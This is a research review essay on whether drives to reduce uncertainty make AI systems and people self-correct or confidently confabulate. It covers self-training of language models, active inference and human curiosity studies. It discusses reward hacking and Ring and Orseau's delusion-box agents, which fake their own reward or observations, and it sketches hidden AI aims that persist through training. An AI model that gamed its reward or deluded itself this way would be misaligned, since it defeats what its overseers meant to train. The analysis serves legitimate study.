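# Learning by resolving uncertainty: self-correction or confident confabulation?

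## The claim and the terms it needs

Learning by resolving uncertainty is the proposal that a system driven to reduce its own uncertainty, or the conflict among its beliefs, will learn and correct its errors without anyone telling it the right answers. Researchers have proposed this for animals, people, robots and, more recently, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the idea's appeal is practical, because right answers are expensive when experts have to write them, and if a question is hard enough, nobody knows the answer.

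A system can stop being uncertain either by finding out what is true or by becoming confident and consistent about something false. The second outcome resembles what psychologists call confabulation, in which a person fills a gap in knowledge with a false answer, given confidently and without intending to deceive. Measuring confidence alone can't distinguish the two outcomes. Which one a drive produces depends on what the drive rewards, and defenders of the idea have at least three different drives in mind.

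### Three versions of the claim

Researchers who study curiosity and active inference hold that an agent that acts to reduce its uncertainty will come to know the world it acts in. Active inference is a theory, originally about brains, that perception, learning and action all keep variational free energy low. Variational free energy is an upper bound on how surprising the agent's observations are. According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), an organism can lower it in three ways: changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, changing the parameters of its model of the world, or acting on the world to change what it observes. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) applies the same theory to robots that learn by exploring.

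*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) gives the boldest recent statement of this version, a proof about an agent that puts questions to the world and receives answers. If the agent gives enough weight to gathering information, its beliefs end up concentrated on the truth, provided, among other conditions, that its observations differ according to which hypothesis is true. The paper calls this convergence on the truth "self-consistent learning". The name can mislead, because in work on language models self-consistency means only that a model's answers agree with one another.

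Self-training researchers claim that a language model can learn without outside feedback, using agreement among its own outputs in place of an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question many times, treat the most frequent answer as correct, and train the model towards it. Others reward the model for confidence in a single answer. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the first approach assumes that agreement across samples correlates with correctness, and the second assumes that confidence does. Both assumptions are empirical, and they may hold for one model on one set of questions and fail on the next. Whether such rewards can replace verification is still disputed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) tries to explain when they can, and its review of earlier work includes reports of training that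 collapsed and of correct answers lost because the consensus was wrong.

The third version comes from writers on AI alignment, the effort to make the goals and conduct of AI systems match what people intend. They start from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. The psychologist Leon Festinger made the idea famous in the 1950s with experiments in which people revised their opinions to fit their behaviour. The hopeful argument, made in informal essays, is roughly that if a neural network also tends towards states with little internal conflict, a hidden aim that clashes with its trained behaviour will be hard to maintain. Each time developers train away bad conduct, the clash gets worse, until the easiest way to reduce it is for the hidden aim itself to change. Correcting conduct would then gradually correct values. This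 argument is speculative and has an obvious gap, since evolution shaped human brains under tight energy limits, while developers do not select AI systems mainly for energy efficiency.

Another problem is that a clash between belief and conduct disappears whether the conduct or the belief changes. Stijn Bruers, in *On the correspondence between AI-misalignment and cognitive dissonance*, makes this precise with a model that the economists Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich built for people who love animals and eat meat. The model splits a person into two selves with the same preferences for meat, animal welfare and reliable knowledge. The earlier self receives information about how farm animals live and passes it on, truthfully or not. The later self forms a belief from the message and decides how much meat to buy. The earlier self's payoff depends on the welfare that the later self *believes*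 the animals enjoy. So when the news is bad, a false report that the animals live well lets the person keep eating meat with a good conscience.

The later self knows that the earlier one may lie, and so discounts the message. Even so, for some strengths of preference the game settles into self-deception and avoidance of information, most readily when the person cares a great deal about both meat and animals. Only a strong enough preference for reliable knowledge prevents this. Bruers concludes that giving an AI system the same values as its users would not be enough, since the two selves already share all their values. The system's goal would also need a term that penalises deception. The problem arises in the game because the payoff depends on a belief instead of on the fact that the belief is about. The result shows only that this can happen in a simplified game.

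*Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, an essay that treats human reasoning as a design problem, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If a mind has any internal indicator of success, learning will strengthen whatever raises the indicator, including habits that raise it without real success. Someone rewarded for "having accurate views" gets that reward when they conclude that their past views were right. The essay adds that people can also stop thinking about the subject. They avoid the weak points of a belief because looking at them hurts, so discomfort discourages inquiry.

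The AI developer Anthropic raises a related worry in its published constitution for its Claude models. It writes that merely imposed values can "be rationalized away" or create conflict between belief and action. It therefore explains its reasons, hoping that Claude will endorse the values on reflection.

The forum essay *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes an experiment that gave five released models written descriptions of their own identity, many with planted contradictions, and asked how much they would like to switch to various alternatives. Averaged over all trials, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory counterpart. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, models working under a contradictory identity rated that identity highest. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok 4.3 tended to endorse whatever identity it had received. Claude Opus 4.6 usually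 pointed the contradictions out, and sometimes went on to describe them as productive or dismiss them as deliberately planted. The essay gives no error bars, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of the effect. The ratings also fall well short of showing discomfort, since a model trained to follow its instructions may favour the identity in them for that reason alone. The transcripts do show that a model can notice a contradiction without rejecting it.

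### Uncertainty, entropy and calibration

Epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing the capital of Mongolia, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as how a fair coin will land, and no amount of data removes it. A learner driven to reduce uncertainty needs some way to distinguish the two, or it will waste effort on uncertainty it can't remove.

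Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In a language model, the distribution may be over whole answers or over the next token (a word or piece of a word). Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that neither low entropy over tokens nor a high probability for a whole output is the same as a probability of being correct.

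Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, would connect the two. A calibrated system is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

Dissonance here means a conflict among a system's own beliefs, predictions or answers, or between them and its conduct. This definition fits machines as well as people and implies no feeling. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, for example, Liu, Casper and colleagues study cases where a model's stated probability for a sentence disagrees with a probe's estimate of whether the sentence is true. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity.

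### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, drawing one, and repeating. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The trainer has the model write several answers to the same question, gives each a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the strength of the adjustment for each answer is set by its advantage, (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed from the rewards of the whole group. Whether an answer is true affects this calculation only if the reward depends on it.

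A gold label is a reference answer that the trainer knows to be correct and has obtained from outside the model. It is one kind of outside check, a test whose result does not depend on the model's beliefs. Running a program and submitting a proof to a proof checker are others. An intrinsic reward comes from the system's own predictions or outputs, with no outside judge of correctness. Three intrinsic rewards matter for the claim. An information-seeking reward encourages the system to go where it is uncertain, so that it can learn the answer from the world. A majority-vote reward encourages the model to give the answer that most of its own samples give. A confidence reward encourages the model to assign high probability to its own output, or to have low entropy over it.

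The shared label causes confusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classes confidence and majority voting as "intrinsic motivation", a phrase that older work used for curiosity. Yang and colleagues point out that the two can have opposite effects, because rewarding confidence concentrates probability on what the model already favours, while rewarding curiosity leads an agent into unfamiliar states. Evidence that curiosity rewards work is therefore not evidence that confidence rewards work.

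Training on any reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) cites reward hacking among the known failures of training on majority votes, where it occurs when the majority answer is wrong.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. It answers A six times and B four times, and B is correct. If those frequencies reflect the model's probabilities, its entropy over the answers is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. If the model then looks the answer up in a reliable source, all the probability moves to B and the entropy falls to zero. The entropy also falls to zero if training instead moves all the probability to A. A reward for lower entropy is the same in both cases, because entropy depends only on the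 probabilities and not on which answers they belong to.

In practice, training does not treat the two routes evenly. With the gold label B, each B answer gets a reward of 1 and each A answer gets 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every B answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and every A answer about −0.82. Under a majority-vote reward, the A answers get 1 and the B answers get 0. This reverses the signs of the advantages but not their sizes, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer exactly as hard as the gold label would have pushed it towards that answer. A confidence reward equal to the log-probability of each answer gives the same advantages as the vote, because A is the more probable answer and GRPO rescales the difference in reward. Concentrating probability on answers the model already favoured, right or wrong, is called sharpening.

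Sharpening can still raise accuracy without any outside information. Suppose a model splits six to four between two answers on each of a hundred questions, and the majority answer is right on sixty of them. Before training, a single answer is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). After complete sharpening, it is right 60% of the time, and a benchmark would record an improvement of eight points. But on the other forty questions, the model now gives the wrong answer every time, whereas before it gave the right one 40% of the time. Its confidence in the majority answer was 60% before training, which matched how often that answer was right. That confidence is now 100%, although the majority answer is still right only 60% of the time.

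Information gain separates the two routes better than entropy does. It measures how much an observation changes a learner's beliefs about the world, as the divergence of the beliefs after the observation from those before it. Looking up the answer and finding B yields log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. Drifting to A yields none, because nothing was observed. Information gain can still be positive when the new belief is false. If a reference book said A because of a misprint, a reader who trusted it would gain 0.74 bits.

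### Detecting uncertainty, seeking evidence, rewarding certainty

The example involves three activities that discussions of the claim often fail to distinguish. A system, or its trainer, can *detect* uncertainty, for example from a six-to-four split. It can *seek evidence* about the doubtful question by looking something up, running a test or asking. And a trainer can *reward the disappearance* of the uncertainty, however it comes about.

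A system can do any of these without the others. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training language models with less data, uses similar confidence statistics both to select which questions enter training, which is detection, and to reward each response. Only the second use rewards the model for being confident, and *DE-Venus* cautions that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors. Seeking evidence differs from both uses because its result depends on something the system does not control. The agent that Li and colleagues analyse chooses its queries partly by how much it expects to learn from them, but it does not choose the replies.

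Most of the optimism about resolving uncertainty rests on detecting uncertainty and seeking evidence. The worry about confabulation comes from rewarding certainty, especially when the system cannot seek evidence and can earn the reward only by changing its own answers.

### The kinds of evidence

With formal models, researchers can prove what an idealised learner would do under stated assumptions and identify which assumptions the result depends on, but they can't show that any real system meets those assumptions. Experiments with people show how curiosity and inner conflict change belief in minds that certainly have both, though software may not share the mechanism. Agents that explore simulated worlds provide the cleanest tests of whether a drive leads to knowledge or to a fixation on noise, because researchers know the true state of the world and can add noise on purpose.

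Training experiments on language models test the self-training version directly. They need careful controls because a rise in accuracy does not prove that the reward carried any information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* notes that reinforcement learning has improved some models' mathematics even with spurious rewards. Searches for truth through consistency test whether the most coherent set of answers is also the true one, or just one of several coherent sets. Tests of released models show how they behave when asked to recheck an answer or when faced with a contradiction, but not which part of their training is responsible. Experiments that add an outside check to a system and measure what changes give the most direct comparison, because the difference indicates how much of the correction the system could not have made alone.

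## Formal models: seeking information and seeking predictability

An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about the world and revises the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. Theorists use such agents to study a drive in isolation. Because the agent never reasons badly, any failure to learn comes from its objective or its starting hypotheses.

### Three objectives, three actions

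Let w(ν) be the weight of hypothesis ν, and let ν(o) be the probability that ν gives to observation o after some action. The agent's own prediction is an average over its hypotheses, ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) ν(o). With H for entropy and E for the average over what the agent expects to see, it could have any of these objectives:

- to seek predictability, maximise E[log₂ ξ(o)], which is −H(ξ);
- to seek entropy, maximise E[−log₂ ξ(o)], which is H(ξ);
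- to seek information, maximise H(w) − E[H(w | o)], the amount by which the agent expects the observation to reduce the entropy of its weights.

Predictability is the exact opposite of entropy. Both concern only the observations, whereas expected information gain concerns beliefs about the world. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, divide the uncertainty in ξ into epistemic uncertainty about which hypothesis is true and noise within each hypothesis. Expected information gain excludes the noise because it can be written as H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) H(ν), the total entropy minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true.

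Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and the agent can do one of three things. It can pull a lever, which goes up in one world and jams in the other. It can watch a screen that shows one of four pictures at random, whichever world the agent is in. Or it can close its eyes.

| Action | Entropy of the observation | Part due to noise | Expected information gain | Objective that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
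| Pull the lever | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | information |
| Watch the screen | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | entropy |
| Close one's eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 | predictability |

Only the information-seeker learns which world it is in. The entropy-seeker watches the screen forever, and the predictability-seeker sits in the dark and still considers the two worlds equally likely.

Expected information gain depends on what the agent already believes. If it starts out 99.9% sure of the wrong world, it expects to gain only 0.011 bits from pulling the lever. It would still choose the lever over the other two actions, but a very small penalty for pulling it would now be enough to change that choice. A drive for information is therefore weakest when the agent is confidently wrong.

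Rewarding an agent only for the actual drop in entropy at its latest step can also penalise it for discovering that it was wrong. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a falsehood and meets evidence that brings it down to 50%. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the reward is −0.53, although the agent has learned something important. Measured as the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones, the gain is +0.74 bits. The two measures agree when averaged over what the agent expects to see. If later steps are rewarded too, an agent that goes on to become sure of the truth earns the loss back.

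### The delusion box

The agent in the example can shut out the world but cannot falsify what it observes. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes imaginary agents that can do both. Every observation passes through a "delusion box". At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent sees the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

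Ring and Orseau's four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that could have produced its history, and it gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly. The four agents choose actions in the same way but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a 1 every time. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because the reward cannot exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent therefore does better by using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An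 agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box switches to using it when it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches at about 91%.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward. If two faked observations would satisfy the goal and actually reaching it takes five steps, using the box gives the higher expected reward once P exceeds 2²⁻⁵, or one in eight.

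The prediction-seeking agent matters most for the question of self-correction. It scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes before it has identified a world of prior probability ρ. Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, so together they have a higher prior probability than the one actual world, and the agent needs fewer mistakes to learn that there is a box than to learn everything else about its surroundings. Once it has learned that the box exists, it programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and makes no more mistakes. But it also stops observing the world, because the zeros have replaced its observations. If the world can damage the agent's code, the agent faces a dilemma, because it has to learn about threats to survive, and learning requires making prediction errors.

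The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it assigned in advance to its whole history. It gains the most utility from observations that contradict as many of its hypotheses as possible. If it used the box to write its own observations, they would contradict only the hypothesis that there is no box. Observations from the real world can rule out far more hypotheses, so this agent doesn't use the box.

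Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says the first three arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally", and Ring and Orseau call them statements and arguments instead of theorems. The fourth is weaker still, because it covers only an optimal version of the knowledge-seeker that already knows the true environment, and concludes only that this version will not use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. The argument about the reward-seeker looks the most secure, since it needs little beyond the inequality above.

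Hibbard also proposes a remedy for agents that should care about something other than knowledge. The agent infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the modelled world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whom he can't see but believes to be resting in the kitchen. Because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would distort his picture of how they are. The meat-eater in Bruers's game lacked this protection because the payoff depended on a belief. Hibbard demonstrates the remedy with two small examples, not a general proof, and the agent's designers must know enough about the world in advance to specify what in the model the agent should value.

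### From entropy to information

Ring and Orseau describe their knowledge-seeker as choosing actions "to maximize the entropy of the inputs", so of the three actions above it would watch the screen, which has the most entropy. This does no harm in their own setting, because every hypothesis is a deterministic program. Without noise inside the hypotheses, Σ w(ν) H(ν) is zero, and entropy equals expected information gain. The two differ as soon as the world contains chance. The agent's immunity to the delusion box then becomes doubtful as well, since a box with a random-number generator would give it the same kind of unpredictable input as the screen, wherever it went.

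According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter dealt with the problem in 2013 by distinguishing the entropy-seeking agent from an information-seeking agent, which maximises expected information gain. Leike adds an example in which the entropy-seeking agent chooses badly even though the replies it receives are never random. The agent is in one of two possible worlds and can press one of two buttons. Each press either produces a reply or ends the world. The first button's reply would identify the world, but nine times in ten the world ends first. The second button produces a reply half the time, but the reply is the same in both worlds. Leike calculates that the entropy-seeking agent values the first button at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it presses the second, although the first has an expected information gain of 0.1 bits and the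 second has none.

An ordinary Bayesian agent eventually learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it may stay ignorant about what it never tries. Leike reports that the knowledge-seeking agents of the 2013 work also learn the value of actions they don't take. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds this drive for information to AIXI, which on its own can stop exploring too early and settle permanently on a suboptimal policy. BayesExp behaves like AIXI until the expected information gain rises above a threshold, explores for a while, and then returns to collecting reward. With these bursts of exploration, its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero.

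*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements small versions of these agents that run in a web browser. In its "Hooked on noise" demonstration, the agent starts in a maze next to a tile that produces random signals. The tile has so many possible signals that each one is less probable than anything else the agent expects to meet. Two entropy-seeking agents, one scored by −log ξ and the other by −ξ, stopped exploring and kept watching the tile. The information-seeking agent left the tile and explored the maze. Researchers who train neural networks to explore use a noisy television to create the same problem.

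In a second test, Aslanides ran the agents for 200 steps in a ten-by-ten maze where one tile gave a reward with probability 0.75. When the agents modelled each tile separately, the information-seeker visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles over 50 runs, against 86.9% and 72.7% for the two entropy-seekers. With a narrower model, in which the agents knew the maze and were unsure only where the reward tile was, the averages fell to 77.2%, 66.2% and 65.9%, and coverage varied widely between runs. Finding the tile resolved all the uncertainty in the narrower model. The information-seeker then moved at random because it had nothing left to learn, while the entropy-seekers stayed on the tile because it was the only remaining source of randomness.

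These figures reflect more than the effect of noise. The planning program needs a score with an upper limit, but the weakest agent's score, −log ξ, has none, and Aslanides attributes part of that agent's poor showing to this mismatch. In a maze where the source of noise was also the source of reward, both entropy-seekers collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent, and he could not explain the size of the gap. The "Hooked on noise" result is easier to trust because theory predicted it and the design isolates the cause.

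### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, with its aim of keeping free energy low, seems at first sight to recommend closing one's eyes. For observations o and hidden states of the world s, variational free energy is

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o, s)] = −log p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)).

Here q is the agent's current belief about the hidden state, p is its model, and D is the divergence between two distributions. The term −log p(o) is the surprise of the observation, and F is an upper bound on it because D is never negative. The agent can lower only D by changing its belief, but it can also lower the surprise by acting to bring about observations that its model makes probable.

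According to the dark-room objection, a creature that minimises surprise ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because the room offers no surprises once the creature is used to it. Animals plainly don't do this. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark replied that surprise exists only relative to a model, so a creature that evolved to live in dark rooms would be right to stay in one. But evolution has given animals models in which they eat, move about and meet other animals, so they will find a long stay in the dark extremely surprising and leave.

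The reply removes the absurdity, but the outcome then depends on the expectations in the model. An expectation of food gets an animal out of the room without making it curious about anything else. A false expectation doesn't help either, because an animal can also lower its surprise by arranging to see only what fits its beliefs.

Curiosity enters through a further quantity, expected free energy, by which the agent compares plans. For a plan π it is

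G(π) = −E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[log p(o)],

and the agent prefers plans with low G. The first part, the epistemic term, is the expected information gain with a minus sign. In the second part p(o) no longer stands for a forecast. It encodes which observations the agent prefers, as though it expected to get what it wants.

The three actions have seven possible observations: two lever readings, four pictures and darkness. If the agent has no preference among them, p(o) is 1/7 for each, and G is 1.81 bits for the lever and 2.81 for both the screen and closed eyes, so the agent pulls the lever. If it instead prefers darkness, with p = 0.9, and the other six observations share the remaining 0.1 equally, G drops to 0.15 for closed eyes and rises to 4.91 for the lever. The agent then stays in the dark, although it still doesn't know which world it is in. In general, it closes its eyes whenever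 its preference for darkness is more than twice as strong as its preference for each lever reading. The designer can make it pull the lever by multiplying the epistemic term by a large enough weight, in this case above log₂ 54, or about 5.75. The proof by Li and colleagues likewise requires enough weight on information.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley asked whether the epistemic term follows from minimising free energy or was added by theorists. They found that expected free energy is not simply free energy projected into the future, and that what they consider the natural projection actively discourages exploration. If they are right, active inference is an argument for curiosity only in versions that include curiosity in the objective, and it does not support the broader idea that reducing surprise is enough.

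### Taking one's own output as evidence

The agents described so far distinguish their own actions from their observations. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to continue a record of events and may not make this distinction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a model can become certain of something without receiving any evidence for it.

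Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box gets opened. The model then has to choose a box itself without information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it infers that the prize must be in box 1. It predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is still one half, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2.

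The location of the prize caused the expert's choice, so that choice was evidence of the location. The location does not cause the model's own choice, so the correct calculation treats that choice as an intervention, written do(a) in causal notation, which removes the link from location to choice. Conditioning on the choice gives P(prize in 1 | a = 1) = 1, while intervening gives P(prize in 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½. The model should therefore learn about the location only from what it finds in the box, not from having opened it.

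Here, looking inside once would correct the model. When outcomes are noisy, the error can persist through many observations. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three twenty-round runs that counted the model's own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine twice. In three runs that treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine.

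The model fails because it counts its own choices as evidence. Suppose it plays machine 3. Counting this choice as evidence multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, so playing and losing doubles them overall. Playing and winning multiplies them by 18. Either way, the model grows more confident in the choice it has just made. If the choice is instead treated as an intervention, it doesn't change the odds, a loss divides them by 3, and the model soon detects a poor machine.

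Language models are exposed to this because they condition on a single stream of text that contains both their own writing and the user's. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined restaurant bot that keeps going back to cheeseburgers however often the customer corrects it. Another route to sharpening is to include a model's output in the data for its next round of training, which they point out will confirm the biases the model already had.

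The error is negligible when the user's words or other observations identify the situation clearly, because the model's own output then adds little. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching, in which an expert looks at each situation the model has got itself into and shows what the expert would have done there. The expert has to be present during training. They know of no general way to do this from recordings alone, because a recording stops being usable at the first point where the model does something the expert didn't.

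### From ideal agents to trained networks

Most of these results assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true world. If it doesn't, the agent can gather information forever and only become surer of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. Designers can't always solve this by listing every possibility. A six-by-six maze with two kinds of tile has 2³⁶ possible layouts, about 70 billion, and Aslanides and colleagues report that storing them would exhaust a computer's memory. Their programs had to use simplified models, plan only six steps ahead and simulate only 600 futures per decision.

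The starting weights matter as much as the list. Leike proves that for any computable way of behaving, some starting weights make AIXI stick to it as long as it keeps earning a tolerable reward, because they make every departure look disastrous. Aslanides programmed an example in which the agent was nearly sure that the neighbouring squares were traps where it would lose 5 points a step forever, whereas it would lose 1 by waiting. The agent reasoned perfectly from those beliefs and stayed in its corner for the whole run, so it never learned that there were no traps.

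A deeper difference from trained networks is that an ideal agent's drive only selects its actions, while Bayes' rule alone determines its beliefs. The prediction-seeker with its delusion box has stopped learning, but even it has not confabulated, because it believes nothing false. Training a neural network on a reward changes the same parameters that hold its knowledge, so a reward for certainty can directly change what the network believes.

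Expected information gain loses some of its protection when the learner is a neural network. A network keeps no explicit list of weighted hypotheses from which to calculate the gain, so its designers need a substitute, such as how much its predictions change or how far several networks disagree. The system being trained produces that estimate, so the estimate reflects the system's errors. In the prize-or-frog case, the deluded model's uncertainty falls from one bit to zero when it picks a box, so by its own estimate it has gained one bit from an event that carried no information. The estimate can just as easily be too low. A network that is confidently wrong about something will put a low value on checking it, and a reward based on that estimate gives it little reason to look.

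## Experiments with people: curiosity, dissonance and confabulation

People can't calculate expected information gain any better than a neural network can, but they look things up all the time, often with nothing to gain from the answer. George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist, proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from noticing an "information gap" between what we know and what we want to know. The gap is unpleasant, and closing it brings relief. *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2016) argues that a theory of curiosity has to explain why curiosity is intense, why it makes people impulsive, why the answer so often disappoints, and why curiosity fades so fast. For example, someone who wonders what the stranger walking ahead looks like from the front stops caring when the stranger turns a corner.

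People do not search for information to fill a gap they have not noticed, so curiosity, like the ideal agent's drive for information, should be weak when someone is confidently wrong.

### Curiosity and memory for answers

Kang and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, had 19 students read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity and their confidence in the guess, and then saw the correct answer. They were most curious when they were moderately confident, and less curious when their confidence was very low or very high, as Loewenstein's account implies. In a separate experiment, students took a memory test one to two weeks later. They were more likely to remember the correct answers to questions they had first guessed wrong if they had been curious about them.

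Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) had volunteers rate their curiosity about a long list of trivia questions, and dropped the ones each volunteer could already answer. Volunteers then saw the remaining questions in a brain scanner, with a 14-second wait before each answer. During the wait, a stranger's face appeared. In a surprise test soon afterwards, volunteers recalled about 71% of the answers they had been very curious about and 54% of the others. They also recognised the faces from the high-curiosity waits slightly more often (about 42% against 38%), although the faces had nothing to do with the questions.

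The result for faces suggests that curiosity helps people remember whatever they encounter, relevant or not. The experimenters supplied true answers in both studies, but nothing in either design would have protected a curious volunteer from learning a false one.

Confidence in a wrong answer seems to keep people from looking for the right one more than it keeps them from learning it. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that when people were told the right answer, they corrected errors they had been sure of more reliably than errors they had doubted.

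### A reward for making sense

Chater and Loewenstein treat curiosity as one form of a broader drive for sense-making, which they compare to hunger and the need for warmth. The body regulates its temperature automatically, for instance by sweating, but people also feel cold, which makes them fetch a sweater. Similarly, the brain automatically interprets the information it receives, but people also feel puzzled, which makes them look for information they lack.

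They measure sense by brevity. If K is what someone is trying to explain, B their background knowledge and e an explanation, then the total length to be kept small is

C(e, K | B) = C(e | B) + C(K | e, B),

the length of the explanation plus the length of the detail it leaves unexplained. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, give the example of the string GNIKAMESNES. At first a reader has eleven unrelated letters to remember. Once they spot "sensemaking" written backwards, they have only a familiar word and a reversal, so the insight has saved nine units.

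Feeling rewarded for such savings is useful because the value of knowledge is hard to forecast. To judge in advance what a fact is worth, a person would have to imagine every situation in which they might use it, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially the further ahead they look. They would also have to work out how learning one thing changes the value of learning the next. Anyone who sought only knowledge with a foreseeable use would learn too little. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the feeling to a government subsidy for basic research, which funds work before anyone knows which discoveries will be useful.

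The problem is that the reward for finding an explanation depends on facts people already know, so they get it before the explanation has had to predict anything. Chater and Loewenstein compare video games such as Angry Birds to empty calories because the games keep giving players the feeling of working something out, even though what they work out isn't useful.

The same drive can lead people to avoid evidence. Chater and Loewenstein assume that people can't choose how to interpret what they see, but can choose whether to look. A lecturer can't read teaching ratings of 2 and 3 as 9 and 10, but can throw the ratings away unread. This seems odd, because a theorem of coding theory shows that new information never makes the best description longer *on average*. Chater and Loewenstein explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose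 an experiment has a 70% chance of simplifying a scientist's picture of the field by one unit, and a 30% chance of complicating it by two. The expected improvement is 0.1 units. But if losses are felt twice as strongly as gains, the expected feeling is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, and the scientist has a motive not to run the experiment.

People also want to believe that their lives are going well. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Limited computing power adds to the problem. An ideal Bayesian agent would weigh every hypothesis, but people seem to hold one at a time and modify it locally, so they rarely reconsider the beliefs it rests on.

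Conspiracy theories fit the model less neatly than Chater and Loewenstein suggest. In their description, a typical one is very long but accounts for every detail, so C(e | B) is high and C(K | e, B) is low. But the model adds the two terms together, so a theory that adds more to the first than it takes off the second should score worse than a simpler account, and something else has to make it attractive. It may flatter the believer, or the believer's background assumptions may make it look simpler than it is. Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that borrowing an explanation from other people takes much less effort than constructing one.

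The drive has some experimental support. Chater and Loewenstein describe a study by Evers and colleagues in which most students preferred a set of cheap pens, each a different colour, to a notebook. When the set contained two extra pens that repeated one of the colours, most students took the notebook. They apparently gave up something of value for a tidier set. But the study doesn't show that people will accept a falsehood because it is tidy. For that claim, the two papers rely mainly on argument and on other people's research into bias.

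### Dissonance after the replication

In Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people reduce a conflict between their beliefs and behavior by changing whatever is easiest to change. Since they can't undo an act, they tend to change their attitude to fit it.

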